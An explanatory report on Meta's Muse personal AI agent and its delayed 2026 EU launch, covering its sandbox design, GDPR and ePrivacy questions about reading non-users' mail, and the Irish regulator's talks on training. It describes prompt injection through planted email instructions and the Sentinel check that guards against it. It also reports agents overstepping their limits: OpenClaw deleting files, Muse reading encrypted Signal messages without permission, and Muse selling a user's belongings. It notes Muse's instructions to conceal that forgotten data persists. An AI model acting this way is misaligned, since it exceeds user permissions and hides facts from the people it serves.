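# Why Meta's Muse agent reached the European Union three months late in 2026

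## What is Muse, and what does it need to know about its user?

Muse is a personal AI agent made by Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An AI agent carries out tasks through other software, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. Muse can, for example, look up an address, send an email from the user's own account and deal with the reply. It is for people aged 18 and over. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* reported that it was available from 8 September 2026, at first only in the United States. It became available in the European Union on 7 December, when Meta announced the launch there in *Meet Muse* (2026).

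An agent like Muse has to read a lot before it can do anything useful. A person can book a table with a date and a telephone number, but software that picks the evening, finds the friend and writes the invitation needs access to a calendar and a mailbox. Both are full of other people's information, and most of the European questions about Muse arise from that access.

### How Muse works

The user talks to Muse in a chat that looks like a text thread, either in the Muse app, on the web or in WhatsApp. Muse runs on a language model called Muse Spark, which Meta's September 2026 launch post, *Introducing Muse*, describes as the company's most capable model up to then. A language model only produces text, so to make it an agent, engineers put it inside a program, usually called a harness, that turns some of the text into actions. The model writes a command, such as a calendar search. The harness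 runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. This continues until the task is finished or Muse needs a decision from the user. Muse can keep working after the user has closed the app, and it can also make suggestions without being asked.

All of this runs on the Muse Secure VM (virtual machine), a virtual computer in Meta's cloud that is separate for each user. It has its own browser and holds the user's conversations and files, as well as the login details for any service the user has connected. In the technical post *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Tarek Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta's AI division, writes that Muse and its tools run in a walled-off part of the machine, where even a program with full administrator's rights has no such rights over the rest. The services that matter most for security run outside that part, including separate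 models that check the main model's inputs and outputs.

The wall exists because Muse reads text written by strangers. An email or a web page can contain a planted instruction, such as one to forward the whole inbox to another address, and a language model may follow it as if it came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Sheasha writes that Meta's engineers designed the system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack, and tried to limit the damage it could then do. He acknowledges that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

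Muse can only propose actions. A second program on the same machine, the Sentinel, checks each one before it takes effect. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), the Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, and Meta says that Muse cannot override the result.

Muse can read or act in another service, such as an email account or a calendar, through a connector, a link that the user sets up. The first connectors covered outside services as well as Meta's own Instagram and Facebook. Permission to read and permission to act are separate, so a user can let Muse read mail without letting it send any. Users can also limit a permission to one task or one transaction, or have it expire after a set time. If a service has no connector, Muse can write one, provided the service has a programming interface. GeekRadar's *Meta's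 Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) points out that Muse may still be able to use the service's website through its browser.

Meta says that passwords, including those the user types into Muse's browser, are kept in secure storage that lets Muse use them without seeing them. Muse can pay for purchases through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number and keeps the real card details hidden.

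Even when the user has given it permission to send emails, Muse asks again before what Meta calls sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. The app shows the request so that the user can check the recipient before approving it. Muse also keeps a record, which the user can see, of what it has done and what it plans to do. It takes less risky actions without asking if the user has already authorised them. Meta chose this design because, executives told Axios, people who have to approve every small step may start approving by reflex. Asking too little is also dangerous, as Meta's staff knew from experience. Summer Yue, a Meta employee, had written publicly about OpenClaw, an agent not made by Meta, which deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

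These descriptions of the security are Meta's own, and an outside researcher has found at least one flaw. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story from less than three weeks after the launch, says the flaw could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. The researcher reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays up to $300,000 to people who find security holes. Bounties exist to find such holes, and one report does not discredit the design, but it does show that the separation between users can fail.

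Muse also stores details from conversations and from the material it reads, including things the user mentioned only once, and uses them in later tasks. The user can tell it to forget something.

The basic version of Muse is free, and paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free version should be enough for "the vast majority of users". At Meta's Connect conference, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said he expected Muse to make a profit over time from a small fee on transactions. *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026) quotes this remark and welcomes the fee as a change from advertising.

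### A dinner with a friend

Suppose a user, Clara, types "Arrange dinner with Jonas next week." She has already connected her calendar and mailbox, and has allowed Muse both to read her mail and to send mail from her account. Jonas does not use Muse. According to Meta's description of the system, the task would run roughly like this.

| Step | What Muse reads or writes | Whose data it is | Where it stays | Does Muse ask Clara? |
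|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clara makes her request | Her message, with Jonas's name in it | Clara's and Jonas's | Chat history on her VM | No |
| 2. Muse checks its memory | Stored notes on Jonas, such as foods he avoids | Jonas's | Memory files on her VM | No |
| 3. Muse looks for a free evening | Next week's calendar entries | Clara's, and that of anyone the entries name | The calendar service, with what Muse takes from it on her VM | No, she allowed this when she set up the connector |
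| 4. Muse finds Jonas's address and their last exchange | Earlier emails | Clara's, Jonas's, and that of anyone copied in | The mail service, with what Muse takes from it on her VM | No, for the same reason |
| 5. Muse writes an invitation | A draft with two possible dates | Clara's and Jonas's | Her VM, and both mailboxes once it has gone | Yes, before it sends the email |
| 6. Jonas answers | His reply, and whatever else he put in it | Jonas's | Both mailboxes, with any new notes on her VM | Not before reading, but again before it sends a further email |
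| 7. Muse books a table | Clara's name and telephone number, on the restaurant's form | Clara's | Her VM and the restaurant's booking system | Yes if there is something to pay, otherwise it depends on her permissions |

(The last step may fail for a reason that has nothing to do with Meta. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.)

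By the time Muse shows Clara a draft email to approve, it has already read her calendar and part of her correspondence. It did not need to ask again because she gave permission when she set up the connectors. The approval step helps her catch a wrong or embarrassing email but does little to limit what Muse reads.

Clara's virtual machine is the main store for whatever she puts into Muse, but Sheasha says that it sends out "limited data" for inference, which means running the model on a piece of text to get its output, and for telemetry, the technical reports that software returns to its maker. The model needs the relevant words from Jonas's reply to work out that Thursday suits him, so some of what he wrote leaves Clara's machine as an ordinary part of the task.

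To arrange the dinner, Muse needs only a free evening, an address and perhaps a note about food. A connector to a mailbox can give it access to far more than that, since Muse has to search the mail to find the few lines that matter. In *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*, Bell (2026) showed readers of the technology site Engadget how to give Muse its own address, so that a user can forward chosen messages without giving it access to the rest of the inbox. Clara could forward only Jonas's last email, but she would have to find and forward it herself, which is some of the work she wanted to hand over.

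Unlike Clara, Jonas has never agreed to anything with Meta about Muse. The most detailed evidence on what happens to people like him comes from Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), an investigation based on Muse's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser. Time found that every hour Muse updates its notes on the user and on the people who appear in chats, messages and emails it has read, whether or not those people use Muse. The notes cover how the user met each contact, what interests they share, what they have quarrelled about, and the "tensions and alliances" in a group of friends. Each night Muse reviews the day's conversations. The instructions also direct it to infer goals that the user has never stated.

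Instructions are evidence of what Meta designed Muse to do. They are weaker evidence of what any one user's files contain, because an agent may follow them unevenly. But Meta did not dispute the findings. Its spokesperson told Time that Muse remembers what matters to users, "including information about others that you choose to share". That fits Clara, who chose to connect her mailbox. Jonas chose only to write to Clara, so if he mentions in his reply that he has been ill, he has not chosen to share that with Muse.

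The command to forget does not necessarily erase the message in which the information first appeared, and the instructions that Time read tell Muse not to bring this up with the user.

### Doing the task, training models and targeting advertising

If Jonas replies that he has stopped eating dairy, Muse can use that sentence to suggest a restaurant, which is the task Clara gave it. Meta could also use the sentence for model training, which means developing or improving an AI model, to serve products and people unconnected with the dinner. An advertising system could use it to decide who sees an advertisement for oat milk. A person might accept the first use and object to the other two.

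At the US launch, Meta promised that people can choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets, and can change or end that access whenever they want. It also promised that they can opt out of having their interactions used to train its models, and that Muse does not share their conversations, or the data in their VM, with Meta's ad systems.

The promises give users different degrees of control. Muse cannot access an account until the user allows it. Axios reported that Meta could by default train on the queries people sent to its models, unless they found the setting and turned it off, and this was also true in the EU in December. Advertising has no such setting, so users must rely on Meta's promise. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* rightly noted that this promise is a policy rather than a property of the system, so Meta could revoke it. The ordinary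 Muse Secure VM keeps out other users' agents but not Meta. At launch, the company announced another version for later in 2026, the Muse Confidential VM, whose encryption would back the promise with a technical barrier because only the user would hold the key. Muse itself carries no advertisements, and a business built on transaction fees would need them less, but Meta still earns most of its revenue from advertising elsewhere.

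The instructions that Time reviewed tell Muse agents to pass on "shared lessons" from their work, such as when a reminder is most likely to persuade someone, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta confirmed that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole, and said that they do not pass directly from one user's machine to another. This practice does not fit neatly under any of the three uses. It goes beyond doing Clara's task, and whether it counts as model training depends on what Meta does with the lessons. The reply that Time printed does not make clear whether the training opt-out covers them.

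### The two main EU laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU law that protects people when organisations collect and use their personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. It applies to Jonas's data as well as Clara's. Each member state has one or more national authorities that enforce it. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases and works with the others. Meta has its EU headquarters in Dublin, so its lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

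The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts extra duties on the largest digital platforms so that other businesses can compete with them and reach customers through them on fair terms. The duties apply to gatekeepers, which are companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated as controlling an important route between businesses and users. Meta is a gatekeeper. The Commission itself enforces the DMA.

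## Where could people use Muse, and what did Meta say about Europe?

Meta launched Muse in at least six countries before launching it in the EU. The last of these was the United Kingdom, 13 days before the EU launch.

| Market | Date in 2026 | Days after the US launch |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 September | 0 |
| Canada | 18 September | 10 |
| Japan | 23 October | 45 |
| Singapore | 28 October | 50 |
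| Mexico | 5 November (date of the press report) | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 24 November | 77 |
| European Union | 7 December | 90 |

Ingham (2026) wrote on 9 November, in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, that Meta's new markets included Mexico, Singapore and Japan, so there may have been others.

The sources disagree about when Muse launched in Canada. *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore* (Koh, 2026) gives the date as 8 September, the same day as the American launch. But *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent* (Quintet, 2026) reported that day that Canada's App Store did not list Muse. *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026) supports a later date, quoting Meta's post on X from 18 September: "Made it to Canada. Where to next?"

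Meta next launched Muse in Japan, which Japan Today's *Meta launches personal AI agent Muse in Japan* called Muse's first market outside North America. So for the first 45 days of the EU's 90-day wait, people in London and Tokyo couldn't use Muse either. Meta opened Muse overseas during the second half of the wait, but not in the EU.

Meta adapted Muse to each new market by arranging connections to local businesses. In Japan it planned to connect Muse to Mercari, an online flea market, and to a personal finance app. In Singapore it planned to add the shopping apps Shopee and Lazada, the ride-hailing app Grab and Singapore Airlines in stages. Tribuna's *Meta lanza en México a Muse, su nuevo agente de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) lists the cinema chain Cinépolis, the department store Liverpool and the delivery service Rappi among the Mexican partners. Meta had Muse running in Spanish in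 Mexico a month before anyone in Spain could officially use it.

The British launch had the most support from retailers. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and easyJet were connected from the first day, just before Black Friday and the Christmas shopping season. Shopping mattered to Meta. Ingham reports that a quarter of North American users said they used Muse for shopping, more than for any other purpose. Muse reached the EU after Black Friday, and local shopping and travel partners there were still to come.

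On 7 December, the app appeared in European app stores shortly before Meta announced it. *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) reported that users in Romania and Germany had seen it, and *Meta's Muse AI Agent Arrives on the App Store in the EU* (Levytam, 2026) added France and Italy.

It is unclear whether the launch also covered Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Switzerland. Meta's headline names only the EU, and Vegvari noted that the company had not confirmed a full list of countries. The first three are outside the EU but belong to the European Economic Area, which extends much of EU law to them, including the GDPR. Switzerland belongs to neither and has its own data-protection law.

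### The wait as European readers saw it

*Meta dévoile Muse, un agent IA personnel à votre service* (Belfiore, 2026), published on the French technology site Clubic within two days of the launch, described an agent available in the United States. A month later, on 8 October, Clubic's *Muse de Meta passe à la vitesse supérieure* (Ogouchi, 2026) reported that Muse had an iPad app and new functions but was still available only to Americans and Canadians. The full headline adds that Europe "devra encore patienter", or will have to wait a while longer. This implies that Muse would come eventually, but the wording is Clubic's and does not show that Meta had promised anything. Neither the headline nor the summary gives a reason for the wait.

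In November, Clubic reported that the Spaces feature was also unavailable in Europe. Some Europeans gained unofficial access to Muse before December.

Meanwhile, Muse was growing quickly where it was available. In October, Zuckerberg said it had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada after a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Ingham put the number of users there at over 11 million by 9 November. Neither figure shows how many people kept using Muse after signing up.

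### Meta's statements, from September to December

In its September launch post, Meta didn't say when Muse would reach the EU or why it wasn't available there yet. It called Muse "widely available" and said it had built the agent for "billions of people worldwide", but the only country it named was the United States. Meta did announce other plans in the same post, including the Confidential VM, and said support for AI glasses, the payment service Shop Pay and the password manager 1Password was coming soon.

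A few days later, someone on X asked Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about Canada, and he replied "Very soon!" *Meta Says Its New Muse AI Agent Is Coming to Canada* (Vegvari, 2026) reported the exchange on 11 September. His reply was only about Canada, and Meta's "Where to next?" a week later left the question open for other countries.

Ingham quotes Zuckerberg calling Muse "one of our most successful launches ever" and saying that he expected it to serve billions of people, but does not say where Zuckerberg made these remarks. In them, Zuckerberg did not say when Muse would reach the EU or why it was not yet available there. Meta was also guarded about launch dates outside the EU. It declined to comment on Ingham's report that a British launch was weeks away, although that launch followed 15 days later.

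Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, again without formally announcing an EU launch. Six days later a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that Meta had told the Commission about a coming launch, but on the morning of 7 December Vegvari wrote that Meta had still not formally announced one.

Meta did so that day. Its post opens with a ski weekend in the French Alps, fashion in Milan and handmade gifts from Berlin's Christmas markets. The post established the date, but Meta is not known to have explained, in December or earlier, why the EU had to wait.

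Meta's silence about the delay is weak evidence of its cause. Meta might have preferred not to discuss difficulty with regulators, or it might have been working through a list of countries and seen nothing to explain. Japan Today and Koh reported the launches in Japan and Singapore without any explanation from Meta for waits of 45 and 50 days. Without a statement from Meta, the claims that EU law held Muse back and that the EU simply came late in an ordinary rollout are both inferences.

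## What data-protection problems did an agent that reads private messages raise?

On 4 December 2026, three days before Muse launched in the EU, the DPC (2026) published a statement on AI agents and model training. The DPC wrote that it had spent recent weeks in talks with several global technology companies for which it is the lead authority, and had told them about "critical data protection concerns".

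One concern was how much an agent can read. A user who connects an email or messaging account gives the agent access, on a scale the DPC called unprecedented, to what may be some of the most private data about a person. The DPC was also concerned about people in Jonas's position, who probably don't know that the friend they are writing to has an agent, or that it may read and use what they send.

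Several of the companies had planned to train AI models on data that their agents, or similar personalised tools, took from private messages. The DPC told them that this would breach the GDPR and seriously intrude on the private lives of both users and non-users. The companies committed not to do it, and the DPC said it would take further action if necessary to hold them to that commitment.

The talks on special category data had made less progress. The GDPR gives stricter protection to this data, which includes information on health, religion and sexual orientation. Several companies agreed not to train on it, but the DPC's position was that nobody may do so "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". This position leaves open whether a compliant way exists, and talks were continuing.

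The DPC did not name any company in the statement or say that it had delayed a launch. Meta fits the description because the DPC supervises it, Muse can read email, and Meta promised in its EU launch announcement, as GeekRadar reported, not to train on interactions that contain private messages. But the DPC also supervises Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, so Meta's part in these talks is only a reasonable inference.

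It is less certain that the talks delayed Muse. Muse does not have to train on Clara's mail to arrange her dinner, so Meta could have launched in the EU in September with model training switched off and argued about training later. If data protection did hold Muse back, either Meta cared enough about training to wait for an answer, or the regulator's questions went beyond training, perhaps to whether Muse could read the mail at all. The statement covers only training, but the DPC wrote that it would keep assessing other problems with agents, together with the other European authorities.

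The commitments are hard to judge because nobody has published them. KBY Technologies' *DPC* (2026), a trade article on the statement, points out that the DPC did not say whether they are binding or even written down, and that it described what the companies planned to do, not what they had done. The article also repeats a question from the news site PPC Land about whether the commitments cover summaries and inferences drawn from messages. That is a large gap for Muse, which keeps notes on the people it reads about. A promise not to train on Jonas's email protects him less if it doesn't cover Muse's notes on what he wrote.

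### The legal basis for using one email

Suppose Jonas answers Clara's invitation by email. He says Thursday suits him, but he has just found out that he has coeliac disease, an illness in which gluten damages the gut, so he needs a restaurant where he can eat. Muse needs both facts to book a table.

Clara has no duties under the GDPR here, because Article 2 exempts purely personal or household activity. The exemption does not cover a company that provides the means for that activity, but Meta's exact role is open to argument. Most duties fall on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. A processor, which handles data on a controller's instructions, has fewer. Meta could argue that Clara decides what Muse reads and that Meta only follows her instructions. That argument is weaker for the notes on Jonas that Muse writes unprompted, and it fails for model training, which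 serves Meta's own purpose. Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, has published guidance on agents. *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, a summary by Iglesias, notes that these roles need specific analysis when an agent uses other companies' services.

Under Article 6, a controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. The obvious basis for carrying out Clara's task is contract, because Meta has agreed to provide her with an agent and cannot do so without using her data. But this basis covers only parties to the contract, and Jonas is not one. To use his words, Meta would probably have to rely on "legitimate interests", which can include Clara's interest in having her dinner arranged. That seems defensible for this one email, since Jonas wrote it so that Clara could pick a restaurant. It is harder to defend for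 the years of other people's messages that Muse can search while doing the task.

Training is more difficult. Contract is not a plausible basis, because Muse can book the table whether or not Meta ever trains a model on the email. Clara can consent to the use of her own data, but not on Jonas's behalf. Unless Meta asks Jonas, it has to fall back on legitimate interests. (The DMA adds a consent rule of its own for combining data across a gatekeeper's services.)

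The main guidance on legitimate interests and AI is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, is the body in which the EU's data-protection authorities agree on a common reading of the GDPR. It wrote the opinion at the DPC's request, because the national authorities had no shared position on AI models. A company that relies on legitimate interests has to pass a test with three steps:

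1. **Interest.** The company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative.
2. **Necessity.** The use of the data must serve that interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing. The amount of data also has to be proportionate.
3. **Balancing.** The interests and rights of the people whose data it is must not outweigh the company's interest.

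Meta could probably show a legitimate interest, since the EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of one. It is more doubtful that using private messages is necessary. To teach Muse how people answer dinner invitations, Meta could write invented emails or pay volunteers for real ones. Invented emails would lack oddities of real correspondence that nobody would think to make up, but Meta would have to show that this difference matters enough to make private messages necessary.

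Jonas's email is hardest to justify at the balancing step. The EDPB gives weight to what people can reasonably expect, and lists factors for authorities to consider: whether the data was public, how the person is connected to the company, where and in what context the company got the data, and what it told people. Jonas wrote a private email to one friend. Even if he uses Instagram, he has no relationship with Meta as the maker of Muse, and no one has told him anything about how his data is used. The same factors would give quite a different result for a public Instagram post.

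A company can try to shift the balance with mitigating measures, provided they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Excluding all private messages from the training data is about the strongest such measure, and the companies promised the DPC they would do this.

The DPC didn't explain in its statement how it reached its view that training on private messages breaches the GDPR, but the EDPB's test makes that view easy to understand. Still, the view came out of talks, not a formal decision that a company could challenge in court. The EDPB also left the balancing to be done case by case, so a company with good enough filters might have had an argument against the DPC's view.

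Once a model has learned from an email, deleting the email does not remove what the model learned. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data by asking it questions, even unintentionally. If a company unlawfully trains a model that retains personal data and then runs it, authorities decide case by case how far the training affects the lawfulness of running it. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB thinks the unlawful training should not affect its later use. A company that trained on private mail without a legal basis could therefore put its use of the finished model at risk, which is a good reason to settle the legal basis before training starts.

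### What Jonas could expect

Jonas has a right to be told that Meta is processing his data. Article 13 covers people who give a company their data directly, such as Clara, and Article 14 covers people whose data the company gets from somewhere else, such as Jonas. Under Article 14, Meta would have to inform him within a month at most, or, if it uses his data to contact him, when it first does so. The invitation that Muse sends from Clara's account might count as that first contact. A line at the bottom of the invitation explaining that an AI agent will read the reply would solve much of the problem for Jonas.

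It would not help the people whose old emails are already in Clara's mailbox. Article 14 makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the company must then protect them in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Meta could hardly write to everyone who has ever emailed a Muse user, and trying to would itself mean using all their addresses. But a notice on Meta's website is unlikely to reach someone who doesn't know Muse is involved. In the United Kingdom, the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) similarly refers to "users and the wider public".

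Information about the illness is special category data, which Article 9 prohibits using unless one of ten exceptions applies. Neither contract nor legitimate interests is among them. Explicit consent fits best, and it would have to come from Jonas. Read strictly, Article 9 is a problem for training and, if Meta is the controller, also for choosing the restaurant.

Such data is also hard to keep out. In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects data as a block and cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest, Article 9 applies to the whole block if even one item is sensitive. Nearly every mailbox contains such an item. A filter might catch the words "coeliac disease" but miss a remark that Jonas is "back at the clinic on Monday".

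EU guidance doesn't settle this. The EDPB left special category data out of Opinion 28/2024, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. It returned to the subject in July 2026 in draft guidelines on web scraping, the automated collection of text from websites, which were open for consultation until 30 October. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* reports that, under the draft, collecting sensitive data by accident is not automatically unlawful, but only if the developer has concrete safeguards before, during and after training. According to the EDPB's announcement, reproduced by Europrivacy, there is no general exemption from Article 9. The argument about accidental collection would be hard to extend to mailboxes, because people expect strangers to read web pages but not private messages. This uncertainty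 may be why the DPC took a firm line on private messages and a more conditional one on special category data.

Article 21 gives people the right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests. If they do, the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Clara can turn off training in her settings, but Jonas has the same right and no settings to change. He would have to find out that Muse had read his email, write to Meta, and hope that Meta could find his words in the mailboxes of people he knows. The DPC reminded the public of the right to opt out, but that mostly helps people who have an account. Leaving private messages out of training from the start protects everyone else far better.

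Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Choosing a restaurant has no such effect. It would be different if Clara were letting a flat and told Muse to reject the less promising applicants, one of whom had mentioned an illness. Article 22 wouldn't apply if Clara really made the choice herself, but if she approved whatever Muse recommended, it would be much less clear that a person had made the decision.

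Jonas's email also falls under an older law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. Article 5 bars anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing a communication without the consent of "the users concerned", unless the law authorises it. The plural matters because Jonas is a user too, and only Clara has agreed. Meta could reply that Clara may show her mail to anyone she likes, and that an email already in her inbox is no longer in transmission. Whether the protection ends on arrival is disputed.

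The same article requires consent before anyone accesses information stored on a person's device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. Muse normally fetches mail from a server, so the rule may not apply. But Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse in the EU*, cites a November Reuters investigation that found Muse agents had used technical workarounds to read users' encrypted messages in other apps, such as Signal, even without explicit permission. An agent that did this on a European user's laptop would probably breach the rule.

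The ePrivacy Directive also has no lead authority. Each member state enforces its own version, so even a full agreement between Meta and the DPC would not have bound the French or Spanish authorities on this point.

### How the DPC can act before a launch

The GDPR does not require a company to get a licence before launching a product, so Meta could have opened Muse to Europeans on 8 September at its own risk.

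Before launching Muse in the EU, Meta almost certainly had to complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and the measures against them. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one before a company starts any use of data that is likely to put people at high risk, and Muse is a new technology that reads mailboxes on a large scale. Jonas's email is the kind of case the assessment should cover, because it contains health data about someone who is not a user, and Meta did not go looking for that data. If the assessment shows that the risk stays high despite the measures, Article 36 obliges the company to consult the regulator, which has eight weeks to respond and can take six more in complex cases. This is the closest the GDPR comes to a compulsory wait. The combined fourteen weeks are slightly longer than the 90 days Europeans waited for Muse, but that similarity is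 not evidence that a consultation took place, and the DPC did not mention one in its December statement.

Most of the DPC's work before launches is voluntary. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a report the DPC published in September 2026, describes the regulator's supervision of AI as a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". A company brings its plans to the DPC before it starts using people's data. Staff read the documents, question the company and usually make recommendations, and the company can then change the product. The aim is to find serious risks before a product reaches the European market.

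The DPC's *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026) covers 2021 to 2025, so it doesn't deal with Muse. In those five years the DPC discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies, roughly three a month. The companies included Meta, and the technologies included agents. Most of these contacts ended in recommendations, but the DPC says it is ready to intervene urgently when a company does not deal with a risk properly.

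The most common problem was transparency, or what companies told people. It came up in 72% of the supervision staff's decisions, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Some companies thought they had legitimate reasons to withhold information, for instance that fraudsters could evade a detection system if they knew how it worked. The DPC told companies that explaining afterwards doesn't make up for failing to inform people beforehand. Informing people beforehand is difficult with an agent, which may read thousands of strangers' emails within minutes of a user connecting an account.

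AI has become a large part of the work of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner, told a conference in Dublin in May that AI made up 25% of the DPC's contact with companies, and that 79% of that contact concerned generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). Generative AI therefore accounted for about a fifth of the DPC's contact with companies.

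LinkedIn's case is one example of how this process can go. In March 2025 the company told the DPC that it intended to train generative AI on its European members' data. By November, according to LexisNexis (2025), the DPC had got LinkedIn to narrow the plan, justify it better, explain it more clearly to members, protect minors and offer an opt-out. The DPC said that this was not an approval and that it would keep watching, so a company that completes the process has fewer objections to worry about but no guarantee.

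Companies take part because the DPC can later order them to stop using the data, under Article 58, or fine them up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 83. It fined companies €530.77 million in 2025, and €4.04 billion in total since the GDPR took effect in May 2018, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). In urgent cases, section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act lets it ask the High Court to suspend the use of data immediately, as it did in 2024 over Grok, the chatbot of the social network X. Kelly and O'Shea explain that X had at first switched on data sharing for its EU users by default. Meta had paused its own AI training plans in Europe in June 2024 without an order.

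A company facing these powers may well wait until the regulator has no more objections. If it does, the regulator will issue no refusal or order, and outsiders will be unable to tell the wait from an ordinary business decision. The absence of any order against Muse is therefore weak evidence that the DPC had nothing to do with the delay.

### The companies' case for training

In its statements on the EU launch, Meta defended Muse by citing users' control over it and their separate virtual machines. This defence addresses concerns about access to users' data more than it justifies training on that data. It also depends on users understanding what they have agreed to. Hutchinson mentions a man who unwittingly gave Muse permission to sell his belongings on Facebook Marketplace. Muse sold them and arranged for the buyer to collect them from his home.

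There are still good reasons to train on this data. An agent makes mistakes that its engineers did not foresee, and they can use records of real tasks to see where those mistakes happen. If Muse often misreads "Thursday might work" as a firm yes, Meta will discover this much faster from thousands of real exchanges than from examples written in an office. Better training would also benefit Jonas, because Muse would be less likely to book a table for him on the wrong evening. A model that never learns from Europeans' habits and languages will probably serve them less well than it serves Americans. An opt-out also brings in many more people than an opt-in would, because most people never change a default setting.

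EU institutions accept parts of this. The EDPB recognises that developing an assistant may be a legitimate interest. The DPC, the Irish regulator, argues in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that innovation and regulation "can and must co-exist". Data-protection rules slow the launch of language models in Europe, according to a study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). People who wait for a product miss any benefit it would have brought them, but a delay can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix something.

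The companies' arguments are good for training on what Clara types to Muse, because she knows that she is using a Meta product, can find the setting, and gets something in return. They are much weaker for Jonas's email, because he gets very little in return and has no practical way to refuse. The DPC made about the same distinction. Its statement objected to training on private communications and, with the qualification about full compliance, on special category data, but not to all training on what people do with an agent. But Clara's chats with Muse will often repeat what Jonas wrote. If she types "Jonas has coeliac disease, find somewhere else", his diagnosis is in her own message, and a rule about private messages may not cover it, although Article 9 still would.

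### Guidance on agents and plans to change the GDPR

When Muse launched in the United States, European regulators had published little on agents for private individuals. The longest document was the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 71 pages of guidance from February. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, calls the AEPD the first European authority to publish such detailed guidance on the subject, a month after a shorter commentary from the ICO. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* describes how the guidance matches GDPR duties to typical features of agents, such as memory and planning. But the AEPD wrote it for organisations that use agents in their own work. A company that lets an agent handle customers' complaints can decide what data the agent sees and inform the customers, whereas a private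 user like Clara is not going to write a privacy notice for her friends. The EDPB was also working with the Commission on guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, and planned to publish them in 2026, according to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Meanwhile, the EU was debating whether to make AI training easier. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws meant to reduce companies' costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

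The Council wants to add an article to the GDPR that would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, AI companies often rely on this basis already, but their right to do so is contested, and the article would put it into law. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. Jonas's email would therefore still fall under the regulation.

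Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner who has brought several major cases against Meta, told The Irish Times that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use" (*Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026). After the Council's vote, his organisation, noyb, called the result "digital expropriation" (*AI*, 2026).

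The change might matter less for private messages than either side suggests. A company that relies on legitimate interests has to balance them against other people's rights, and the new article refers to that same legal basis. Jonas's email would still be private, and he would still not know that Muse had read it. The change would give companies firmer legal support in ordinary cases, such as training on Clara's own requests.

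None of this was law when Muse reached the EU. The Council, the European Parliament and the Commission still had to negotiate a common text, and the Parliament had not yet agreed on its position. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political groups were far apart in October. Cornelißen wrote that the Parliament would probably settle its position in February 2027.

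## Which EU competition and AI rules applied to Muse?

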